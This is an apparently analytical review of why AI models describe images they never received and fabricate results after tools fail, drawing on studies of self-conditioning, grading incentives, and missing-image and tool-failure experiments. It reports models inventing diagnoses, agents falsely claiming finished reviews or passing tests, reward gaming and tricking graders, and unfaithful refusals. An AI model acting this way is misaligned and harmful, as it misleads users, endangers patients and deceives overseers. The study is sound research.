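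where KL is a measure of how far the student's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, warns that the student may have to "reproduce a behaviour it cannot justify from its own observations". *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) points to evidence that this kind of training can suppress checking and self-correction. It is easy to see why: a teacher that already has the solution has little need to check anything, and the student copies its confidence. An unchecked result is not yet a fabricated reference, but it becomes one if the student also implies that it did the checking.

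### Treating its own words as evidence

In a model's training text, people who wrote "unchanged" in a scan report had nearly always seen an earlier scan. Once the model has written "unchanged", the likely continuations are therefore phrases that someone who had seen an earlier scan would write, such as "compared with the study of 12 March".

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) analysed this problem in *Shaking the foundations* with a puzzle about two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, without being told where the prize is, learns that each box gets opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. These predictions are correct for the expert. But if the model chooses a box itself, it picks at random and then predicts the prize with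 certainty, when the right probability is one half.

The error lies in the step from an action to its cause. After a word w, Bayes' rule gives

P(h | x, w) ∝ P(w | x, h) P(h | x)

The factor P(w | x, h) belongs there if a radiologist wrote the word, because the radiologist knew h. If the model picked the word without knowing h, the word says nothing about h, and the factor should go:

P(h | x, do(w)) = P(h | x)

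Here do(w) is the standard notation for a value that was set from outside rather than observed. In the example with 1,000 patients, the probability of an earlier scan should stay at 60% after the model writes "unchanged", but the model continues as if it were 100%. The model need not represent either probability explicitly, since continuations learned from radiologists have the same effect.

Ortega and colleagues simulated a longer case, a gambling game with five options. The recorded expert picks the best option 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The best option pays out with probability 0.75 and the rest with 0.25. When the model treated its own past choices as if the expert had made them, it settled on a wrong option in two of three runs, even while the payouts were poor. When it did not treat its own choices as evidence, it found the best option in all three. These six runs illustrate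 the mechanism but don't measure how often it matters in practice.

Self-conditioning has a limited effect on reports written in one go. A model that samples each word given the words before it reproduces the overall mix of reports in its training text, so 48% of its reports would still contain a comparison. However, a report with one invention will tend to have several that agree with each other. Self-conditioning can do more damage when outside information keeps arriving after the model has committed itself, as it does for an agent. If an agent writes that it has checked the settings file and then receives an ambiguous tool result, its own sentence may influence how it continues. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the incoming observations reveal the hidden fact and large when they are uninformative, so self-conditioning should do far less harm after a clear "file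 not found" than after an empty reply.

A direct test would be to replace "unchanged" with "normal" in a half-written report and let the model finish it from the same X-ray. If later comparisons become rarer, the model's own earlier words were producing them. The existing counts are only weak evidence of this effect. If the comparison lines from Banerjee and colleagues' original generator had been scattered at random, they would have appeared in about 74% of its reports. They appeared in only 51.6%, so they cluster. But radiologists' own comparisons also cluster, and some of the generator's inputs mentioned an earlier examination.

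Ortega and colleagues argue that more recordings of experts don't solve the problem, because the recordings never show what the expert would do after the model's uninformed choice. They propose letting the model act during training and having an expert say what they would have done at that point. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own outputs, could also correct the habit if the reward depends on whether the evidence was there.

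### How little the loss may depend on the image

Hidden context doesn't obviously explain fabricated references by a chatbot that answers questions about photographs, because its training examples include the photographs. Ahmed and colleagues argue that such a model may still learn to answer without using the photograph, because its loss can be almost as low as if it did use it.

Let Q be a question, V an image and A the answer in the training data. If the true probabilities of the answers are p and the model predicts r, its expected loss is

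H(p) + KL(p ‖ r)

The entropy H(p) is the uncertainty that no prediction can remove, and the KL term is zero only if r = p. The best model that uses the image therefore predicts p(A | Q, V) and has an average loss of H(A | Q, V). The best model that ignores the image predicts p(A | Q) and has an average loss of H(A | Q). Subtracting one from the other gives the cost of never looking:

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

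This is the conditional mutual information, the amount that the image tells you about the answer once you know the question.

Suppose every training example pairs an image with the question "Is there a fracture?" and the image is always enough to answer it. If half the images show a fracture, ignoring them adds at least 0.69 nats of loss per question. If 90% do, the minimum added loss falls to −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.33, and at 99% it is only 0.06. More data with the same mix of questions and answers does not change the added loss per question.

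A penalty of 0.06 is small, but a model with enough training might well learn to avoid it. Ahmed and colleagues say their result shows only that the loss can't rule out a model that ignores images, not that training will produce one. They suggest that training could produce one because the language part of the model learns from a huge amount of text before it is trained on any images. It can then predict many answers from the question alone from the start, which leaves little error for the visual part to learn from. This is plausible, but it is a further hypothesis about training and does not follow from the formula.

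The explanation predicts that models will answer without an image most readily where images add least. Ahmed and colleagues made a rough check with five commercial and open models on 4,751 questions from ten collections, asking each question with and without its image. The image raised accuracy by only 1 percentage point on one set of expert medical questions and by 77 points on questions about scanned documents. Across the 50 combinations of model and collection, models tended to answer less often without the image when the image improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.41). But this relation nearly vanished within multiple-choice questions (−0.07) and within open-ended questions (−0.05), although it persisted in a small group of yes/no questions. Most of the overall pattern therefore reflects a difference between formats, perhaps because models answer more readily when given a list of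 options. The test is also indirect, because a gain in accuracy is not the same as I(A; V | Q), and developers had already trained these models in unknown ways to decline some questions.

### Filling in a missing image

A model that reads every image accurately can still describe one that isn't there. In ordinary training, every question comes with its image, so the loss never includes a case with no image. If two models give the same outputs whenever an image is present, they have the same training loss, even if one replies "I see no image" when the image is missing and the other invents a fracture. The model's behavior without an image is a side effect of what it learned from other training.

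Ahmed and colleagues propose a particular side effect. Writing ∅ for the missing image, they suppose that the model averages over the images that would typically accompany the question:

p(a | q, ∅) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv

where p̂(v | q) is the model's learned sense of which images go with which questions. If one kind of image v* dominates, the result is close to p(a | q, v*), and the model answers as though it were looking at the most likely image. People photograph moles that worry them and hospitals collect scans that show disease, so the most likely image is often a worrying one. This would account for a bias that Asadi and colleagues found in Gemini 3 Pro, whose invented diagnoses leaned towards disease. The diagnoses varied when they repeated a question, which fits an average over many images better than one fixed image.

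This explanation depends mostly on the supposition that the model fills in an image. The loss doesn't force it to, and nothing in the derivation shows that it does. The supposition is also hard to test from answers alone. If p̂(v | q) matches the real mix of images in training, the integral equals p(a | q), the same distribution that a model would learn by ignoring images altogether. A model that imagined a typical X-ray would then give the same distribution of answers as one that recalled the typical answer.

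Ben-Levi and colleagues tried to separate the two by training simple classifiers on models' internal activity. As a proxy, they counted a response as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer with and without the image. The classifiers had to predict this from activity recorded with the image present. On pairs of reworded questions about the same image, a linear classifier was right 72% to 75% of the time for radiology questions that depend heavily on the image, and 57% to 68% for two sets of expert questions whose text gives more away. They take the difference as a sign that both processes occur, but the evidence is thin. They didn't change anything inside the models to see whether the answers changed. They also found no trace of the signal in the vision encoder or the layer that connects it to the language model, so if a false image forms, it seems to form later in the model.

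Asadi and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 scored lower when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they didn't mention the missing image. If the model had used the same answer probabilities both times, it should have scored about the same. The instruction may have made the model more cautious or kept it from reasoning through an imagined image.

If models do fill in typical images, one could control the content of mirages by changing the training data. A model trained mostly on normal scans should invent mostly normal ones. An explanation based on grading helps predict how often a model will answer but is little help in predicting what it will invent.

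More direct evidence supports the broader claim that training without missing images does not protect a model's ability to respond to them correctly. Ahmed and colleagues took Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that described blank images or answered questions about them 72% of the time, and trained it further on only valid images and correct answers. The rate rose to 100%, so training on only answerable questions had removed whatever tendency to decline the model had learned earlier. When the training data also included blank images with a refusal as the correct response, the rate fell to zero.

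Part of the rise may have come from the length of the answers, though. Most were only about a word long, which left no room for a caveat. When the researchers instructed the original model to answer directly, with no further training, the share of mirages over blank and wrong images together doubled from 45% to 90%. Further training on valid images raised it to 96%. So the model could often object to the input but stopped doing so when a short answer seemed to be wanted. A linear classifier reading the original model's hidden states could also rank a valid input above an invalid one 83% of the time, so the model already contained some of the information needed to decline.

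### Grading that favours a guess

Models may fail to use that information because they were trained on scores that reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about false statements of fact. Suppose a correct answer scores one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A model that is right with probability p averages p points by guessing and zero by admitting that it doesn't know, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above zero. On a question with four options, a model that received no image averages 0.25 points by picking one at random and zero by saying that the image is missing.

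To change this, a grader can subtract k points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns

p − k(1 − p)

on average, which is above zero only if p > k/(1 + k). To make guessing worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set k/(1 + k) = t and solve for k:

k = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, 75% needs 3 and 90% needs 9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for 75%, but their formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold in the instructions, so that a single model can adapt to every threshold and developers don't have to agree on one correct penalty.

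Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Their argument also requires that developers train or choose models by such scores. That seems likely, but a benchmark total is not itself a training reward. Kalai and colleagues also reproduce a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. This fits their account but doesn't show that the scoring rule caused the change.

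Penalties for wrong answers would help less with fabricated references than with false facts, because an answer about an unseen image can be right. In Ahmed and colleagues' check, the five models averaged 61% on a set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays without seeing the X-rays. If each wrong answer lost 1 point, blind answers would still average 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22 points, more than admitting that the X-ray was missing. A 3-point penalty would lower the average to −0.56, but a model could still bluff on the questions it found easy to predict. To remove the incentive altogether, the grader has to check what the model received as well as whether the answer is right.

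If grading is the main cause, changing the scoring rule while keeping the same training questions and images should change how often a model bluffs. If hidden context is the main cause, bluffing should decrease little unless the input includes the missing evidence or some sign of whether it exists.

### Rewards for work that looks finished

Graders often can't mark a long report right or wrong as they could a single answer, so they have to judge how good it looks. Many developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, and then train the main model to score well with it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that such reward models learn people's preference for confident, fluent answers, so a plausible fabrication can score higher than an admission of ignorance.

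The arithmetic resembles the penalty for wrong answers. Say an agent has reviewed half the files. If it claims a full review and the grader believes it, it earns 1 point. If the grader catches the false claim, with probability d, it loses c points. An honest account of the partial review earns a points. The false claim has the higher expected reward when

(1 − d) − dc > a, or d < (1 − a)/(1 + c)

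With no credit for honesty and no penalty for lying, a false claim scores better on average than an honest report unless the grader catches it every time. If honest partial work earns half a point and an uncaught false claim earns one point, the grader must catch at least half of the false claims to remove that advantage. Adding a 3-point penalty for each caught claim lowers the required share to one in eight. A grader who reads only the final report, and not the transcript, will catch very few false claims such as "I read every file". Giving credit for honesty and letting graders read the transcript may therefore reduce false claims more than harsher penalties alone.

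According to OpenAI, models can learn during reinforcement learning to be overconfident, cheat or trick fallible graders, because succeeding at this earns a high reward. Smyth and colleagues cite two related studies from 2026, one by Greenblatt on agents that aim at "apparent success", and one by Højmark and colleagues on reinforcement learning that makes models more sensitive to what they think graders reward. Smyth and colleagues also found that agents often overclaim. This is consistent with OpenAI's account but can't establish it, since they tested finished models and did not vary the training reward.

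A model can also learn to make false reports from correct rewards. Suppose that in training the test program always ran, and the agent wrote "all tests pass" only when they did. The agent may have learned to report the test results, or it may have learned to write "all tests pass" whenever it finished a piece of code. Both habits would have looked the same in training, but when the test program crashes in use, the second produces a fabricated reference. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means the model has learned the wrong goal from correct rewards. If the agent had instead sometimes written "all tests pass" after a crash in training and the grader had wrongly rewarded it, that would be reward gaming.

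A developer with the training records can tell these two causes apart by searching for false reports and checking how much reward they received. If many received full reward, the grader needs fixing. If there were hardly any because nothing failed during training, improving the grader will change little, and the training needs tasks in which tools fail and inputs go missing. Ahmed and colleagues describe the same gap for images, where a model never trains on tasks with the image missing.

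OpenAI changed both the tasks and the rewards when it trained GPT-5. It gave the model tasks with disabled tools, missing images and other obstacles, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish. Because OpenAI made both changes together, we can't tell from the improvement that followed which of the two problems OpenAI's earlier models had.

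## Experiments that remove the image

Researchers can measure how often a model describes an image it never received by asking about an image without attaching one. Asadi and colleagues did this in March 2026 with the leading models of the time. They also gave models standard tests of image understanding without the images, and the models kept most of their scores. Showing that models ignore the images they do receive would require different evidence, though many readers drew that conclusion from the second result.

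### Questions about images that were never attached

For the first experiment, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds, license plates, circuit diagrams and paintings. They sent each question as plain text with no other instructions. If a question could make sense without an image, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image." GPT-5 judged whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of answers that did neither.

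The leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had mirage rates above 60% on average, and newer versions of a model sometimes had higher rates than older ones. The answers were detailed, but the details differed from model to model. Without a histology slide, GPT-5 identified kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle. For one astronomy question, GPT-4.1 answered Saturn, Gemini 3 Pro answered Mars and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the Moon. Gemini 3 Pro also reported counting 98 people in a crowd image it had not been given.

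The rate depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. When the researchers added a common evaluation instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. They also noticed that consumer chat apps pointed out a missing image more often than the same models did through an API, the interface that programmers use. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question largely removed that difference and also raised the rates through the API. So models seem to infer whether an image exists partly from the wording of the request.

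Prompts can also make models decline more often. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) made questions unanswerable by hiding, blurring or contradicting the evidence. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined only 1.2% of the unanswerable questions in one of the paper's two sets, and GPT-5 declined 4.9%. With a prompt that spelled out consequences for wrong answers, they declined 41.7% and 37.2%. Accuracy on the answerable questions fell by 1 point for Claude and 6.5 points for GPT-5.

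To see what a model invents, Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, a heart tracing, a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole, 200 times each, with nothing attached. "Normal" and no diagnosis at all were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Several of these diseases need urgent attention, including melanoma, carcinoma and a severe type of heart attack. An app that loses an upload could therefore send a healthy person to hospital. However, the researchers tested only one model, told it that an image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which encourages it to name a disease. They also did not compare the invented diagnoses with those of real patients.

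Phantom-0's questions presuppose an image, so the model may simply be going along with the user. It seems right to include this premise in the test, because a user whose upload has failed will ask the same kind of question. The mirage rate therefore measures how models respond to a false premise, not how often they would bring up an absent image unprompted.

*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) uses prompts that list the inputs a model receives. When the researchers withhold an input, they also delete it from the list, which avoids the premise that it is present. However, a model that answers from the remaining input may not be fabricating anything, so this design can't replace Phantom-0.

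The scoring is a more serious weakness. A mirage is defined as describing an image, but GPT-5 checked only whether an answer expressed uncertainty or mentioned the missing image. It would therefore count "please see a doctor" as a mirage and miss an invented description that included one cautious phrase. These errors push the rate in opposite directions, and Asadi and colleagues don't report checking GPT-5's scores against human ones. It would take a very large error to explain away rates of 60%, let alone 90%, but I would not read much into small differences between models, especially within a single category, where one answer moves the rate by ten points.

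### Test scores without the images

In the second experiment, Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six established tests with and without the images. The mirage score is

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on MicroVQA, a test about microscope images. Without the images, it answered 456 of 1,042 questions correctly, or 43.8%, so its mirage score was 43.8/61.5, or 71%. Models' mirage scores averaged 70% to 80% over the six tests. Scores on single tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical tests at the upper end.

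The table shows scores for three models on the three tests for which the researchers give counts, calculated from those counts. The last column shows accuracy with images after a cleaning procedure, explained below. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | With images, cleaned test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 | 15.4 |
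| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71 | 22.1 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 | 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 41.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 | 39.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 67.1 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 | 68.2 |
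| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 72.8 |

Asadi and colleagues write that every model, on every test, scored more without images than it gained from having them. Their own counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 32.1% without images on MicroVQA and gained 36.7 points with them, and on MedXpertQA-MM it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points.

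The mirage score also includes lucky guesses. If a model scores 75% on yes/no questions with images and guesses at random without them, its mirage score is 50/75, or 67%, even though it learned nothing from the text. MicroVQA has five options, so random guessing scores 20%. Subtracting that from both of GPT-5.1's accuracies lowers its mirage score from 71% to 57% (23.8/41.5), which is still a large share to get from the text alone.

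Some of the accuracy without images may come from memory, because the tests are public and models may have been trained on their questions and answers. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and found that naming the test in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy. Memorized answers can inflate a mirage score, but they can't explain the results on Phantom-0, because its questions have no correct answers to memorize.

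To test how well a model could do from text alone, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 100,000 public training questions from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice test on chest X-rays, with the images removed. Qwen2.5-3B is a small model that can't process images, and it was released about nine months before ReXVQA. On held-out questions, it beat every leading image model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Radiologists don't score especially high on this test. In the reader study in *ReXVQA* (2025), three readers scored between 65.7% and 77.3% on 200 cases, and Google's medical model MedGemma scored 83.8%.

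The small model was trained on 100,000 questions in the style of the exam, while the radiologists presumably had not practised on such questions. The model's success shows that many of ReXVQA's answers can be inferred from the wording of the questions and options. The image models did not have the same training, so they may not have used the same clues.

Radiologists do much better relative to AI when a question's wording doesn't hint at the answer. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists answer a balanced set of 200 yes/no cases. The radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%.

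### Cleaning the tests

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for comparing models on an existing test:

1. Run every model on the test without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model got right.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any training set, and remove the questions it gets right too.
4. Compare the models on the remaining questions, with images.

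They skipped the optional step and still removed 74% to 77% of the questions in the three tests. Much of this could be luck. If three models guessed at random on five-option questions, at least one model would be right on about 49% of them (1 − 0.8³). B-Clean therefore discards many questions that do need the image.

The accuracies on the cleaned tests are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is below what random guessing would score. This can happen because the cleaned test contains only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, so it is wrong again whenever it repeats its earlier answer. The remaining questions are probably also harder, even for a model that uses every image. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the results as absolute scores or comparing them with those of models outside the set.

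The paper emphasizes the changes in ranking, which occurred on two of the three tests. In both cases GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place, but they finished 2.0 points apart on 514 questions and 1.1 points apart on 428. Differences that small could easily be noise. The loss of GPT-5.1's 8-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU-Pro is more informative, because it suggests that much of the lead came from questions that at least one model could answer without the images.

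### Why telling a model to guess lowers its score

To find questions that don't need the image, test designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three tests in the table when it was told that the image had been removed and instructed to take its best guess and give its reason. It did better without this instruction in 23 of the 30 MMMU-Pro subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2.

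They infer from this that the model works in at least two ways. When told to guess, it relies cautiously on obvious clues, but when it proceeds as though an image were there, it also uses hidden patterns in the questions. If so, the usual check misses many questions that models can answer without the image.

The practical conclusion holds whatever the cause, because a check that lowers the model's score will miss questions. The inference about two ways of working is less secure. The added text said the image was missing, asked for a guess and a written reason, and contradicted the rest of the prompt, which still told the model to answer from the image. If GPT-5.1 had memorized some test questions, an unfamiliar instruction might also have made the answers harder to recall. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length, saying the image is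 missing without asking for a guess, and repeating all the tests on questions that no model has seen. Asadi and colleagues tested only one model and describe their account of the mechanism as inferential.

### Whether models use the images they do have

Press coverage often extended findings about missing images to images in general. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* attributes only "the remaining 20 to 30 percent of overall performance" to the image, though it notes that the researchers don't dispute that models can process images. Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, went further, taking the study as a sign that many jobs requiring visual understanding are probably safe until entirely new techniques arrive. Asadi and colleagues write that they do not claim models never use images. In Live Science's *AI 'mirages'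 mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate*, Asadi said that models are "very good at interpreting images".

The figure of 20 to 30 percent doesn't follow from the mirage score. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right with images, and 50 of the same 70 right without them. The text was enough to answer those 50, but the model may still have used the images when it had them. It could have used the image for all 70 correct answers or for as few as 20.

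A better test is to change the image and see whether the answer changes when it should. Lotfinia and colleagues kept each yes/no question fixed and swapped in another patient's X-ray. The correct answer stayed the same for some of the new X-rays and reversed for others. A model that uses the image should change its answer only when the correct answer reverses.

Of the five models that take both images and text, three used the image to some extent, but even they kept roughly half of their correct answers when a new X-ray reversed the right answer. Google's Gemma-4-26B, for example, changed 54% of its correct answers in that case and kept 78% when the right answer stayed the same. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question regardless of the image. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed about 15% of its correct answers when the right answer reversed and 14% when it didn't, so the image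 affected its answers without making them more accurate.

They then removed the X-rays. Gemma-4-26B declined every question about whether a finding was present, but Qwen3-VL-32B kept answering and reproduced 64% of the correct answers it had given with the images. Qwen was also one of the three models whose answers followed the swapped X-rays, so answering without an image doesn't show that a model ignores images when it has them. LLaVA-Med, by contrast, ignores images it is given. These are open models answering yes/no questions, so the proportions may well differ for the large commercial models that Asadi and colleagues tested.

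The share of its score that a model keeps without images also depends on the test. For *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new questions about 540 images, with an emphasis on details one has to see. Without the images, the accuracy of six open models fell to 1–9% on these questions. On the original questions, taken from existing tests, it fell from 40–69% to 5–9%. Some of the drop may come from models pointing out that the image was missing, since such replies earn no marks. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models generally answer from the text.

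### Looking for mirages inside the model

When a model answers correctly with the image present, its output can't show whether the image mattered. In *Mirage Probes* (June 2026), Ben-Levi and colleagues looked in the model's internal activity for a sign of whether it did. They used the proxy described earlier, labeling an answer mirage-like if the model writes much the same thing without the image.

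The researchers labelled an answer non-mirage-like if the model expressed uncertainty or asked for the missing image, and they set aside unclear cases. To keep the classifiers from learning which topics went with which label, they reworded each question four times and looked for pairs about the same image in which one wording was labelled mirage-like and the other non-mirage-like.

On radiology questions, linear classifiers using the activity of two open models were right 72% to 75% of the time. A classifier given only the words of the answers was right 59% to 62% of the time, so the activity seems to carry some extra information. On MedXpertQA, the smaller model's activity classifier was right 68% of the time, compared with 67% for the words alone, based on only 18 paired examples.

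Another version of the classifier reached 96% to 97% on radiology by using the difference between the model's activity with and without the image. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the classifier may only be recognizing the model's objection to the missing image. That objection is what makes a question count as non-mirage-like, and the activity without the image probably includes it.

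A more basic limit is that the proxy shows only whether removing the image changed what the model wrote, not whether the model used the image. A classifier that predicts the label has learned something about how the model would behave without the image, but it can't identify which answers were based on the image.

Ben-Levi and colleagues also use their results to argue that some mirages come from the question's wording and others from a false image that the model forms internally. For this they measure how much the question Q helps the model towards the correct answer a*, compared with an empty prompt Q₀ ("What is the answer?"):

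PHI = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | Q₀)

For the smaller model, PHI averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, which corresponds to the question making the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely. On the radiology questions it averaged −0.41, so the question made the correct answer less likely, yet mirage-like answers were common. The paper suggests that the model must be imagining an image in these cases, but PHI only tracks the correct answer. If the wording makes a model confident of a wrong answer, PHI is low and the model may give that answer with or without the image, so no imagined image is needed to explain it.

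Another of their results counts against a simple version of the idea. They trained separate classifiers on questions a person could answer without the image and on questions a person could not. If the two groups involved different processes, separating them should have made the signal clearer, but accuracy stayed between 58% and 61%. Ben-Levi and colleagues reply that people and models may need images for different questions.

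### Newer models

Models released later in 2026 still answer questions when the image is useless or missing, though some now object much more often. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3, with matching, unrelated and all-black images. They report mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% across all inputs, but only three quarters of those inputs were invalid. Among the invalid inputs, the rates are 76% to 100%. Ahmed and colleagues found similar failures with blank and wrong images in the models they later retrained.

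Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest repeat of the removal experiment, in *Science Edge Evaluation*. They tested 28 models on 1,116 laboratory science questions with and without the images. When the images were missing, the prompt still included instructions to read them and give an answer. The models acknowledged the missing image in only 9.2% of 31,248 responses, and the rate varied widely between models.

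| Model | Acknowledged the missing image | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.7 | 51.2% | 37.0% | 12.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.5% | 53.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.0% | 53.7% | 19.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8.8% | 44.2% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.0% | 30.6% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.8% | 54.9% | 31.4% |

Han and colleagues counted an acknowledgment only if the model also withheld an answer. The other 90.8% is therefore not a mirage rate, because it also includes any guesses with a clear warning, empty replies and safety refusals. Safety refusals were common for Claude Opus 5.5, which refused 500 of the questions even with the images.

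OpenAI's GPT-5.5 acknowledged the missing image in 13.1% of its responses, GPT-5.6 Sol in 15.0% and GPT-6 Astra in 48%. OpenAI has trained its models on tasks with missing images since GPT-5, and tests them on chart questions with the charts removed, but that alone doesn't explain why the rate didn't rise sharply until GPT-6 Astra. Greater general ability doesn't seem to be enough, since Gemini 4 Argon had the highest accuracy with images of all 28 models but acknowledged the missing image in only 0.8% of its responses.

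These results also show that a lower mirage score does not necessarily mean a model relies more on images. GPT-6 Astra's score is 37% and Gemini 4 Argon's is 57%, but much of the difference comes from Astra admitting that the image was missing. Astra withheld an answer on 536 questions, and each of those counted as wrong. On the remaining 580, it was right 38% of the time, while Gemini was right 32% of the time on the questions where it did not object.

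## Experiments in which a tool fails or returns nothing usable

A failed tool usually sends something back, such as an error message, an empty table or a string of unreadable characters, whereas a missing image leaves the model with nothing in its place. The model then has to work out whether the tool's reply answers the question. Researchers study this by giving a model a request that depends on a tool, replacing the tool's output with a prepared reply that can't support an answer, and scoring what the model tells the user. OpenAI tests its own models similarly by breaking their web browser.

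A tool failure is signalled if the tool reports an error, such as a timeout, and unsignalled if the tool reports success but returns nothing usable. For example, a web service can send an empty reply with the status code 200, which marks success.

### Signalled and unsignalled failures

For *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 test items about 16 kinds of fictional internal system, such as banking, flights and medical results. Each item is a request for one exact value, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. The model has to call the tool on its first turn and may call it again, but every call returns the same useless reply.

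Suppose the bank's tool reports success and gives the balance as "#Zx!!". The researchers sort the possible responses under four labels:

- **Honest report:** the service returned an unreadable value, so the model can't give the balance.
- **Unfaithful refusal:** "I am not able to access account balances." This is false, because looking up balances is what the tool is for.
- **Hedged answer:** the balance appears to be #Zx!!, though this may be corrupted.
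- **Fabrication:** "The current balance is $4,182.30", or "The current balance is #Zx!!", with no warning.

They call fabrications and unfaithful refusals "dishonest", whatever the cause. Their main results cover Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 688 of the items. The other 336 were requests for something outside the tool's described purpose, so a model could truthfully refuse them on those grounds.

When the prompt included an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned, 14.10% of responses (97 of 688) were dishonest, and all but one of these were fabrications. Without that instruction, the rate was 10.17%. The table gives the rates by type of failure, with 86 items in each row.

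| Tool's reply | Dishonest, no instruction about tool output | Dishonest, told to use the tool's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server error (signalled) | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout (signalled) | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Outdated or expired value | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Needed field missing | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Empty result | 5.8% | 8.1% |
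| Text cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |

Sethi and colleagues conclude that signalling matters more than anything else they varied. The 45.3% needs some care, because their definition of fabrication includes copying the useless value into the answer, and they do not report how often the model copied a value and how often it invented one. A made-up balance is much worse than "your balance is [REDACTED]", which lets the customer see that something is wrong and refers to nothing the model didn't see.

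Copying can't explain the whole difference. In the last three rows of the table, the tool's output had no value where the answer should be, but the model was still dishonest in 22 of 258 cases (8.5%) when instructed to use the tool's value. After signalled failures, it was dishonest in none of 172 cases.

Part of the risk of fabrication seems to come from what a tool's reply contains, whether or not it includes an error. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested this by varying the reply at the same point in the same tasks. Their four agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server. The agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 35.2% of runs when the reply held plausible but incomplete data, 19.8% when it was empty and 16.0% when it was an explicit denial.

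In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the true figure was 48,750. The agent had no basis for its claim about all rows, but the tool was mostly at fault because its reply showed no sign of an error. Reasoning gives an agent some chance of noticing such gaps. When Kaynar and colleagues made the agents act without writing out their reasoning, the fabrication rate across all fault types rose from 17.3% to 25.6%.

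### A line for declaring failure

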